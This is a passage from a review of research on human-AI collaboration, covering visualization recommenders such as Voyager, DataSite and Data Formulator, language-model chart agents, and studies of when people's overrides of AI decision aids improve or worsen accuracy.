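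*Voyager 2* (Wongsuphasawat, Qu and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison with a new version of the tool and 16 new participants. Voyager 2 keeps PoleStar's manual controls and adds a panel of charts related to the one the user is working on. It also has "wildcards", which let users leave part of a chart open. For example, a user can put region on one axis and "any quantity" on the other, and get a chart for every quantity in the data.

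| | Voyager | PoleStar | Voyager 2 | PoleStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of variables shown | 100 | 31 | 102 | 23 |
| Combinations users interacted with | 41 | 27 | 41 | 17 |
| Favoured for exploration | 15 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Favoured for answering specific questions | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

(The other seven participants in the second study had no preference for specific questions.)

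Voyager and Voyager 2 unsurprisingly showed more combinations, since they draw charts that nobody has asked for. The number of combinations people interacted with is better evidence, although it includes any chart under the mouse pointer for half a second. In the second study, participants also interacted with 93% of the individual variables using Voyager 2 and 79% using PoleStar. So the recommendations got people to look at more of the data.

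The evidence that participants learned more is weaker. They bookmarked about as many charts with PoleStar as with either version of Voyager, and were about equally confident that they had explored the data comprehensively. With the original Voyager, 69% of the bookmarked charts included a variable that Compass had added. This suggests that the additions were useful, but it doesn't show that PoleStar users would have missed those charts, since they could have added a second variable themselves.

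### Recommendations and specific questions

The preference for PoleStar when answering specific questions almost disappeared in the second study, probably because Voyager 2 users could build whatever chart they wanted, while Voyager users had to steer the gallery towards it. If so, people objected to losing manual control but didn't mind having suggestions beside it. But the two studies had different participants, who said which tool they valued for specific questions and weren't timed answering any.

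In *Deconstructing Categorization in Visualization Recommendation*, Lee, Setlur and colleagues (2021) observed how 24 employees of a software company divided their time between manual controls and recommendations in a tool that offered both. People used the recommendations when they didn't know the variables, were just starting, or had run out of ideas. They used the manual controls when they had a definite hypothesis or when building a chart was less work than finding it among the recommendations. They also combined the two, for example by adjusting a suggested chart that was nearly right.

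This study also found a danger in relying on suggestions. Participants had to choose from four possible answers to a question about which groups of cars included more cars with eight cylinders. The recommendation panel showed charts for only three of them. Many participants who used the panel answered from those charts and never checked the fourth group. Another participant had come to trust the system to show anything interesting, and moved on to the next hypothesis when it showed nothing interesting.

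This resembles automation bias, except that the charts were correct and the mistake was assuming they were complete. The user can reject any suggestion but may not notice that something is missing. Lee and colleagues suggest telling users what they have and haven't examined. A participant in the Voyager 2 study had a related worry about the suggestions: "it's also spoiling that I start thinking less".

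### DataSite: recommending findings

Voyager users have to spot patterns in the charts themselves, whereas *DataSite* (Cui, Badam and colleagues, 2018) looks for patterns automatically. As soon as the user uploads a dataset, DataSite starts calculating averages, correlations, clusters and regressions, and it posts the results in a feed like those on social media. An entry might show a correlation of −0.76 between engine size and miles per gallon, and the user can open it to see a scatter plot with a trend line. Users can search and filter the feed, move a chart into the main window to edit it, or ignore the feed and build their own charts.

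Cui and colleagues compared DataSite with PoleStar in a study of 16 people, and with Voyager 2 in a study of 12. Participants used each tool for 20 minutes, on the same two topics as in the Voyager studies, and said aloud what they were finding. With DataSite, they covered 30% more variables than with PoleStar and found twice as many charts they thought worth talking about.

Participants saw fewer combinations of variables with DataSite than with Voyager 2 (43 on average, against 54), because they had to open an entry to see its chart. But they found more charts worth talking about (14.5 on average, against 11.6). Eleven of the 12 participants preferred DataSite for exploration, and a majority also preferred it for specific questions, which surprised the researchers. A short description of a pattern may therefore be more useful than another chart. However, some participants found DataSite's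 feed overwhelming or hard to understand, and one said Voyager 2's charts were more intuitive.

Participants' statements about the data were mostly correct with all three tools, with no reliable difference between them. But the patterns they described might not hold up in new data. Eight numerical variables form 28 pairs. If none of the pairs were related and an analyst tested each at the usual 5% level, they would still expect 1.4 "significant" correlations by chance. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also that the feed could weaken analysts' independent thinking. Chance patterns can also mislead an analyst who looks through 100 charts by eye, but the feed makes it easy to forget how many calculations were run to find the entry that stands out.

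### How much does the ranking matter?

All these studies compare whole systems, so they can't show whether the ranking of the charts was responsible for their results. Zeng and colleagues tested this by putting four recommendation algorithms behind the same interface, each combining one of two ways of scoring charts with one of two ways of searching for them. One scoring method was Voyager's. The other, Dziban, builds on Draco and also favours charts that look similar to the current one. One search method added a single variable to the user's chart, and the other could add more, up to a total of three.

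Seventy-two people took part, 18 for each algorithm. They answered two questions with definite answers, such as which type of film was most often based on a book, and did two open-ended tasks. Zeng and colleagues found no clear difference between the algorithms in accuracy or completion time. The method of adding one variable at a time showed people more combinations of variables, but they didn't interact with noticeably more. They found this method easier to use and more efficient.

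So recommendations may help mostly by giving people a set of readable, related charts to browse, and less through the exact order of the charts. This is plausible because people can scroll past weak suggestions to find better ones. A system that showed only its top chart would depend much more on its ranking.

The experiment by Lee and colleagues also suggests that presentation matters. Half of their participants saw suggestions grouped under headings such as "Filter" and "Enhance" (which adds a variable). The other half saw the same suggestions shuffled, without headings. During open exploration, the first group drew 171 insights from the recommendations and the second group drew 96. The headings and the order changed together, though, so the study doesn't show which of them helped.

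The study by Zeng and colleagues doesn't establish that ranking is unimportant. It had only nine people for each combination of algorithm and dataset, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The two scoring methods are also closely related, and neither is designed to find the most interesting variables. Nobody worked without recommendations, so the study doesn't show that any of the algorithms helped.

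*EVis+* (2026) takes a different approach and bases its recommendations for geoscientists on scientific papers. Two researchers tried it on their own data and compared it with configuring every view themselves. The recommendations changed how they reached a finding more than how quickly they did so. This is only an early indication, because there were two participants and one was a co-author of the paper.

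### What people and software usually do

Voyager's division of work is typical of its field. Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues analysed 86 papers from about two decades in *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2026), and classified in detail 36 systems that their designers called mixed-initiative. The software recommended possible actions in 19 of the 36 systems. People set limits on acceptable solutions in 18 and edited the recommendations in 14. About half the systems offered the user a few options to choose from.

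Designers rarely let the software act without approval, and Monadjemi and colleagues found no system that worked fully autonomously and handed tasks back and forth efficiently. Nor did they find one in which the software explicitly set or changed the goal of the analysis. They attribute the low levels of automation partly to a preference for human control and partly to a lack of capable software. The second reason is much weaker now. (They also expect language models to lead to more systems that ask about the user's intentions, as LookOut did.)

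They place the original Voyager at the highest level of automation they observed, where the computer acts and then informs the person, because Voyager specifies each chart completely. Voyager 2 ranks lower because users can specify parts of a chart themselves. But a suggested chart changes nothing until the user acts on it, so Voyager also fits the description of software that offers options. The ladder of automation describes Voyager poorly because it doesn't distinguish between drawing a chart and acting on what it shows.

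Only eight of the 36 papers compared their system with a person or software working alone. The most common reason for combining the two was that a person alone would be too slow, and none of the papers said that the combination would be faster than software alone. Monadjemi and colleagues expect that, as AI improves, designers will increasingly have to show that adding a person gives a better result than the AI working alone. The comparisons with PoleStar can't show this, because a person did the exploring in all of them.

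## Data Formulator: making charts together with a language model

Voyager can chart only the fields that are already in a table. Analysts often want to chart something else, such as a percentage or a ranking, and have to calculate it first. Data Formulator, an open-source tool from Microsoft Research, has a language model write the code for these calculations. Users lay out a chart by dragging fields onto it, as in Tableau, but they can also add fields that don't exist yet and describe them in a few words.

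### Why a chart may need a different table

Wang, Thompson and Lee (2023), in *Data Formulator*, explain the problem with a table of daily temperatures in two cities, which begins like this:

| Date | City | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Seattle | 51 |
| 1 January | Atlanta | 45 |
| 2 January | Seattle | 45 |
| 2 January | Atlanta | 47 |

This works for a chart with the date on the horizontal axis, the temperature on the vertical axis and a colour for each city, but not for a scatter plot of Seattle's temperature against Atlanta's, because neither city has its own column to drag onto an axis. The analyst first has to reshape the table into one row per date, with a column for each city. A bar chart of the temperature difference between the cities needs another column, containing 6 for the first day and −2 for the second.

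Some tools let people avoid this by asking a language model for the whole chart. But "compare temperatures in Seattle and Atlanta" could mean any of these three charts. To rule out the other two, the analyst would have to describe the axes and colours, which is easier to do by dragging. Even "difference" is ambiguous, because the analyst may or may not want the minus sign. In an example from the paper, Data Formulator offers both versions and the analyst picks one.

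The first version used a language model only to calculate new columns. To reshape a table, users filled in a few rows of the table they wanted, and a separate program searched for a way to produce those rows from the original. This was precise but confusing. While learning the tool, three of its ten test users entered plausible values instead of real ones from the table.

### From table to chart

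Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Formulator 2*, replaced the two methods with one. Suppose an analyst has this table of electricity production, with invented figures in terawatt-hours, and wants to know how the countries rank by the share of their electricity that comes from renewable sources:

| Country | Year | Fossil fuels | Nuclear | Renewables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2000 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
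| A | 2020 | 150 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 2000 | 30 | 55 | 15 |
| B | 2020 | 20 | 50 | 30 |

The analyst and the software make the chart as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a line chart and drags "Year" onto the horizontal axis and "Country" onto colour. The table has no ranking, so the analyst types a new name, "Rank", on the vertical axis and adds the instruction "rank by renewable share each year".
2. Data Formulator 2 writes a description of the chart in Vega-Lite, a language for specifying charts. The description already contains the chart type and the position of each field. Only the details of "Rank" are blank, such as whether it is a number or a category.
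3. The software sends the language model the instruction, the field names, some example values from each column and a few sample rows. The model writes out the goal in more detail, including any intermediate fields it needs, and then writes Python code to calculate them.
4. The software runs the code. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries to repair it.
5. The software uses the new table to fill in the blanks in the description, and draws the chart.

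The new table should contain these values:

| Country | Year | Renewable share | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2000 | 20% | 1 |
| A | 2020 | 25% | 2 |
| B | 2000 | 15% | 2 |
| B | 2020 | 30% | 1 |

The chart has two lines that cross, because B overtakes A.

The analyst chose the type of chart and what each axis shows, and the model decided how to calculate the ranking. If the analyst had typed "Rank" without an instruction, the model would also have had to guess what to rank by. Changes that need no new data, such as different colours or swapped axes, don't involve the model. The analyst makes them directly and sees the result immediately. Wang and colleagues chose this division partly because the models of the time were better at transforming data than at editing charts.

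### Going back and branching off

Data Formulator 2 keeps each version of the data in a branching history, along with the instruction that produced it and any charts made from it. The analyst can open an earlier chart and continue from there, for example by asking for only the five countries with the highest carbon emissions. The model then receives only that branch's history, so instructions from abandoned branches can't affect its output.

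For each follow-up, the model rewrites the earlier code to start again from the original table. Suppose the analyst now wants to count nuclear power as renewable. The model can make this change because the original table still contains the nuclear figures. The table of ranks doesn't, so a model that could only transform that table further couldn't make the change.

Analysts can also edit an old instruction and run it again. This makes a bad guess by the model easy to undo, as it was in LookOut, where users could close an unwanted calendar window. It helps only if the analyst notices the mistake.

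### What people did with it

Wang and colleagues tested the first version in 2023 with ten data scientists and applied scientists from a large technology company. After about an hour of training, the participants reproduced six charts of Covid cases and city temperatures in about 20 minutes on average. They needed an average of 1.6 attempts to create each new column, and their descriptions were about seven words long.

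In the study of Data Formulator 2, eight people, mostly software developers and data scientists, recreated two analyses by a professional data scientist, one about the earnings of graduates in different subjects and one about the profits of films. The analyses contained 16 charts, 12 of which needed new data. Everyone finished all 16, in an average of 19 minutes for the first analysis and 33 for the second, though six people needed hints. Two of those six had asked for colours in their instruction and didn't realise that they also had to put a field in the colour slot.

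The participants used the history in different ways. One had forgotten to ask for only the top 20 films, and fixed this by going back and adding it to the old instruction. Another saw no value in going back over finished work, and successfully built a similar chart in five short steps, keeping all the intermediate tables.

Participants said ChatGPT would have needed longer instructions for the same charts. That is plausible, but nobody in the study used ChatGPT or any other tool for comparison. Participants also had a picture of the correct result for 12 of the 16 charts, so the study shows that they could make a chart they already had in mind, but not how well they would explore their own data.

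### When pointing is better than describing

*State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) surveys 48 systems that combine language models with charts, maps or other graphics. Users can type to the model in 34 of them. The model also works with buttons, sliders or similar controls in only 15. Brossier and colleagues think typing is common because it is easy to connect to a language model, not necessarily because it works best.

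They conclude that direct manipulation is better for fine adjustments and for things that are hard to name, such as an exact shade, a camera angle or one unlabelled dot among hundreds. Words are better when people have a general aim but don't know the steps. (Their survey contradicts itself about one system, InterChat. In one sentence its users prefer words when they are unsure what they want, and in another they prefer words for well-defined tasks.)

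Some of the advantage of direct manipulation may disappear as models improve. The survey cites a test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 95% of simple charts right but did worse when the request specified colours, sizes or labels. A stronger model should follow such requests more reliably. But someone who wants a slightly darker blue often has to try several shades to find the right one, and even a perfect model wouldn't make that shade easier to describe beforehand.

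Users can also combine selections on a chart with typed questions. *Intelligent Drill-Down* (Zheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for examining smaller and smaller parts of a dataset. When a user drags a box over some dots in a scatter plot, the system records the selection as an exact condition, such as an income of at least 100,000 and an age of at most 30. The model receives this condition along with the user's typed question, so the user can ask about "stress by region" without specifying which people to include.

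Zheng and colleagues tested the system with 20 computer science and data science students, who explored one dataset with the full system and another with a reduced version, for 20 minutes each. The students recorded an average of 6.6 insights with the full system and 3.9 with the reduced one. They could type and click in both versions, but the full version added a record of their selections, written insights from the model and better suggestions for what to examine next. It is therefore unclear whether combining words with pointing caused the difference.

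Such gaps are common. Only 25 of the 48 papers in the survey by Brossier and colleagues report a user study, with a median of 12 participants. Ten of those 25 measured accuracy or similar performance, and seven measured task time. Most relied on questionnaires and interviews. The survey found no standard test for comparing how people interact with these systems, so the evidence that people like the systems is stronger than the evidence that people reach correct conclusions with them.

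### Agents that choose the charts

Users of Data Formulator 2 decided on every chart themselves, but later versions can do this for them. Microsoft's *Data Formulator v0.5* describes an agent mode in which users give a high-level description, and agents plan the analysis, transform the data and draw the charts. The developers still wanted users to steer, and in *Show HN* (2025), a post announcing a new release, they rejected the idea that the future of data analysis is just an "agent to do all for you".

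*Data Formulator 0.7*, a May 2026 post from Microsoft Research, describes a version that connects to company databases. Its agents can inspect data, write and run code, specify charts and suggest further questions. They can produce many tables and charts in one go, and they ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, which one participant in the earlier study had wanted. Users can still edit charts by hand, see the intermediate steps and branch off from any of them.

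The user now has to watch for charts that the software didn't draw, which are easy to overlook, as with Voyager's recommendations. An analyst who asks an agent how the use of renewable energy has developed may get a chart of the total amounts. In the example, A produces more renewable electricity than B in both years, so the analyst would conclude from a correct chart that A is ahead and might never ask about shares.

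Agents with this much freedom have been rare in research. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 systems published between 2006 and 2025, which had 207 agents in total, including the human users. The software agents had little autonomy. Most acted only when something else triggered them, and people gave most of the instructions. But Stähle and colleagues searched for papers that used the term "mixed-initiative", so they would have missed many tools designed to work alone.

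### Plausible charts from wrong calculations

The worst mistakes in this kind of work are ones that leave no trace in the chart. Here are three ways in which a model's code might rank the two countries:

| What the code ranks by | First in 2000 | First in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable share of all electricity | A | B |
| Amount of renewable electricity | A | A |
| Renewable share, with nuclear power left out of the total | B | B |

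Only the first version does what the analyst asked. The other two produce equally tidy line charts with the same labels, but they lead to opposite conclusions about which country was ahead throughout. Data Formulator 2's automatic repair wouldn't help, because it responds only to code that crashes, and all three versions run.

In an example from Wang and colleagues' 2023 paper, a user asks for a seven-day moving average of Seattle's temperature, meaning the average of each day, the three days before it and the three days after it. The model instead averages each day with the six days before it. That is also a moving average, but it makes every warm or cold spell appear three days late. The user notices this by inspecting the result and writes a more precise description.

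The paper itself seems to contain a similar error. Its excerpt from the table of corrected averages lists 24.2857 degrees for 31 December, although Seattle's temperature was 48 that day and 42 the day before. The data end on 31 December, so only four of the seven days being averaged are available. The code probably added up those four days and divided by seven, since seven times 24.2857 is 170, the sum of four days averaging 42.5 degrees. It is unclear whether a person or a model wrote the code. On a chart, the error would look like a sudden cold spell at the end of the year.

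### How people checked the results

Participants in the study of Data Formulator 2 usually found mistakes by looking at the chart. One saw far too many colours after asking for individual subjects instead of broad categories. Another noticed a strange pattern after asking for "women" and getting the number of women instead of the percentage. However, in the cases Wang and colleagues describe, the participants' own requests were wrong or vague, so these cases don't show that people would notice when the model misinterprets a clear request.

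Participants checked less obvious calculations by reading the code, looking at values in the table, or reading the model's step-by-step explanation of the code. Sarkar recommends this kind of explanation, but it helps only if it is specific. For example, "calculate the renewable share" fits two of the three rankings, while "divide renewables by the sum of fossil fuels and renewables" shows that the total leaves out nuclear power.

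Checking values has a similar weakness. Country A has no nuclear power, so its share in 2000 is 20% whether or not the code includes nuclear power in the total. An analyst who checks that row will find nothing wrong. For B in 2000, the correct share is 15%, but code that leaves out nuclear power gives 33%. A spot check can catch the error only in rows where the right and wrong calculations give different results, so the analyst needs some idea of what might have gone wrong to choose which rows to check.

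Some participants also checked the code and tables only for the simple early steps, then assumed that the more complicated steps built on them were right. One participant read the definitions of new fields but worried less about the code, and felt some pressure from the study not to spend long on unfamiliar code. This looks like automation bias, though it is also a sensible way to save time if the early steps predict how reliable the later ones are, and the study doesn't show whether they do.

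In the 2023 study, nine of the ten participants said it was helpful to see the code, and seven said the example values were helpful. On average, participants rated the trustworthiness of the generated data at 4.7 out of 5 and the tool's help in verifying it at 4.1. They had pictures of the correct charts to compare with their own, which people doing real analyses don't have.

Brossier and colleagues describe WaitGPT, a system that offers a different check. It draws the model's code as an editable diagram of successive steps, which could help users notice a missing step even if they can't read Python.

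Neither Data Formulator study planted wrong calculations to see how many people would notice them or which check would help most, so neither gives a detection rate. The 2026 study of Intelligent Drill-Down by Zheng and colleagues doesn't give one either, but it does report error rates. With GPT-5, 9.7% of the generated code failed to run, which users would notice, and 14% of the written insights contained hallucinations, which they might not. The researchers counted only insights that participants had confirmed from the charts, but nobody else checked them.

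One of those insights suggests that this was not enough. As an example of the deeper findings their system made possible, Zheng and colleagues mention that mindfulness practice is a "critical mediator" of low anxiety in women. A chart of filtered data can show that women who practise mindfulness report less anxiety, but not that mindfulness is the reason, even if every number in the chart is correct.

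Data Formulator 2 lets people build an analysis in small steps, which makes checking easier because they can compare each chart with the one before. When an agent produces a batch of charts, the user has many steps to check at once. Microsoft Research says that version 0.7 provides "verifiable, reproducible code for every result", but rerunning the code will repeat any mistake in it.

Better models don't necessarily solve this, because they also make it easy to produce more charts. If each chart has a 5% chance of a hidden error, and the errors are independent, a batch of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one. A model that makes a fifth as many errors lowers that chance to 18%. But if the user uses the better model to make 100 charts, the chance rises to 63%, and the user has five times as many charts to search for the mistake.

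## Decision aids: when a person's final say improves the result

Data Formulator leaves its users to draw their own conclusions from a chart, whereas a decision aid recommends a conclusion, such as "fracture" or "no fracture", which a person then accepts or overrides. This lets the person catch the model's mistakes, but people also reject correct advice, so their final say can make the result better or worse.

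### Counting good and bad overrides

Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer. If the person accepts the model's answer, the team is right whenever the model is right. If the person overrides it, the answer flips, so the team is right only when the model was wrong. Call an override good if it corrects an error and bad if it replaces a right answer. Then, with everything measured as a share of all cases:

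$$\text{team accuracy} = \text{model accuracy} + \text{good overrides} - \text{bad overrides}$$

If a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a person corrects 5 of its 10 errors but also overrides 10 of its right answers, the team is right in 90 + 5 − 10 = 85 cases. The model would have done better alone, even though the person caught half of its errors.

A person's overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them correct a model error, and this gets harder as the model improves. A model with 99% accuracy makes one error in 100 cases, so at most one override in those cases can be correct. Two wrong overrides would then make the person and model together less accurate than the model alone.

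To see how much skill this takes, let *a* be the model's accuracy, *s* the share of its wrong answers that the person overrides, and *f* the share of its right answers that the person overrides. Good overrides are then (1 − *a*)*s* of all cases and bad ones are *af*, so the person helps if

$$\frac{s}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The person in the example overrides 50% of the wrong answers and 11% of the right ones, so they are 4.5 times as likely to override a wrong answer. With a 90% accurate model they would have to be more than 9 times as likely. Here is how the same person would do with other models:

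| Model alone | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15.0% | 7.8% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 88.5% |

In practice, people would probably override a 99% accurate model less often. But to improve on its accuracy, they would have to be more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version of this condition and compare it with data from seven medical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the model's answer, and then made a final diagnosis. Their counts give these figures for a study of bleeding in colonoscopy videos and a study of colorectal lesions:

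| | Bleeding | Lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Model alone | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Good overrides | 8.0% | 11.3% |
| Bad overrides | 13.6% | 4.0% |
| Team | 77.9% | 80.2% |

In three of the seven studies, clinicians working with the model did better than either did alone. In the other four, the model was more accurate than the clinicians, and bad overrides outnumbered good ones. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest it happens because people rely too much on a strong model and stop correcting it.

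In all four unsuccessful studies, clinicians lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In the bleeding study, when clinicians were wrong at first and the model was right, they kept their own answer 649 times and switched 376 times. They gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one only 75 times.

### Costly errors and unfamiliar cases

The identity gives every error the same weight. Suppose each of the 5 good overrides in the first example prevents a missed cancer, each of the 10 bad ones leads to an unnecessary scan, and a missed cancer is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan. The overrides then prevent 100 units of harm and cause 10, so patients are better off even though the team is less accurate than the model.

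A person may also know something that the model doesn't. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts very well whether someone will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. This is a good reason to allow overrides if people recognise such cases, but they don't always. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, Liu and colleagues tested people and models together on examples unlike the models' training data, and the teams did no better than the models alone.

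The identity also assumes that every question has a right answer, and it ignores who is responsible for a wrong one.

### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on accuracy. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

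The main comparison was between the combination and whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

| Combination compared with | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when deciding | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when creating | +0.19 |
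| The better of the two, when people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better | −0.54 |

So AI usually helped people, but on average it would have been better to use only the stronger of the two. (The 95% confidence interval for the −0.23 runs from −0.39 to −0.07.)

People chose from a fixed set of options in the deciding tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in the creating tasks. The gain for creating could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that people can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

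Who was better alone mattered even more. One research team used the same type of interface, participants and AI accuracy for several tasks, including these two:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 bird pictures, people made 17 more good overrides than bad ones, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. With the reviews, bad overrides exceeded good ones by 4 per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. This is plausible, though they didn't test it directly.

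The average may not apply to every system, because results varied enormously between experiments. Choosing the better performer after seeing the scores also makes the baseline slightly harder to beat when the scores are close, because chance helps determine which counts as better. *Confirmation bias* also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect.

People using a model can outperform both the model and people working alone on average, even when no individual does. Suppose two managers would score 60 and 90 alone, and a model scores 80. If the weaker manager copies the model and the stronger one ignores it, their average is 85. That is higher than the 75 they would average alone and the model's 80, but neither manager has beaten the better of their own score and the model's. The company still benefits, because the stronger manager knew when to ignore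 the model. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) raises the possibility that this happened in its own experiment, in which people supported by a language model managed stock better than a fully automated system did.

### Results with language models

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) now have AI agents update their analysis automatically. The version in *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included the AI working alone. The agents may also have made mistakes in selecting studies or extracting numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

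*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial with 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Less experienced people can gain far more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for students without one, but that comparison doesn't show whether the students added anything to the model.

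In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) argue that the form of the exchange matters. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and together they did better than GPT-4o alone. People improved even on questions that the model couldn't answer by itself.

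Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older dataset, in which people saw a model's advice but couldn't discuss it. On every question the model got wrong, people did worse with the advice than without it. This suggests that dialogue helps people deal with a model's errors, but the two datasets differ in their tasks, participants and models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue. A conversation also gives the model more attempts, which may explain some of the gain on questions it had failed. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a stronger one would leave people fewer errors to correct.

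### Whether explanations lead to better overrides

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the source of the older dataset, examines whether explanations help people decide when to override the model. Earlier studies had reported that explanations made teams of people and models more accurate, but the models in those studies were much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow the model more would have helped. Bansal and colleagues instead chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as an average person.

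The study's 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or passages that supported an answer. For the logic questions, the researchers supplied a short argument for the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

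On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%, so their final say did improve the result. Adding an explanation of the model's answer left them at 88%. The other tasks also showed no significant benefit from explanations. In general, people were more likely to accept an answer that came with an explanation, whether or not it was correct. Explanations therefore prevented some bad overrides but also some good ones. (Book reviews were a partial exception. There, explaining the model's answer helped people when the model was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy to spot.)

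Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In their 2026 update, people gained more from using AI, compared with working alone, when it provided explanations. But their judgement may not have improved, since following a usually correct model more often would also make them more accurate.

Results were more encouraging in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 101 radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. When the diagnosis and reasoning were both wrong, radiologists followed them 30.4% of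 the time, almost exactly as often as the group with little or no explanation followed a wrong diagnosis. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong top answer 80% of the time.

However, GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%). When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, step-by-step explanations had no significant advantage. Few cases remained, so this doesn't rule out a benefit. Experts who can check each step against an image may also get more from an explanation than people judging an argument about a logic puzzle.

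### Answering before seeing the advice

People may also accept wrong advice because they never work out the answer themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think first, called cognitive forcing functions. In one, people had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

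The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table compares the forcing designs with designs that showed the advice and an explanation immediately:

| | Immediate advice | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
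| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing people to think made them much better at resisting wrong advice, though still worse than people who never saw the advice. But it didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. The AI was right in three-quarters of the cases, and the averages imply that people in the forcing designs got about 5 percentage points fewer of these cases right. They overrode the AI more often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so there is no evidence that answering first is better than just waiting.

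Users also found the forcing designs more complex. People tended to do better on the AI's wrong answers when they used designs they liked and trusted less, so a company that chooses a design by customer satisfaction may pick one that encourages people to accept errors. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs significantly improved performance on the complete task, which included choosing the replacement, only for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

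The clinicians in the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed also answered first, and many then kept their own wrong answers. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether answering first caused this. But a designer should measure both automation bias and the opposite error of rejecting correct advice, because a change that reduces one can easily increase the other.

### Limiting what the person decides

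If people can't reliably tell good advice from bad, software could combine their judgement with the model's using a fixed rule. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that, for yes-or-no questions, any such rule will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party unless it almost always follows the same party. This holds even if everyone's probabilities are calibrated. The safe arrangement they identify is for one party to correct only the other's obvious errors. For a strong model, this would mean keeping the override for cases like the broken leg and discouraging its use on close calls.

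The theorem is about guarantees, so a fixed rule can still work well in a particular field. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, although no single person has the final say in such a group. People and models made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out.

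Another option is to give the person and the model different parts of the task. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments that divided the work this way had better results on both comparisons. This is only an association, and the experiments may have differed in other ways, but it fits the team's earlier explanation for the results on creating tasks.

### The right to contest a decision

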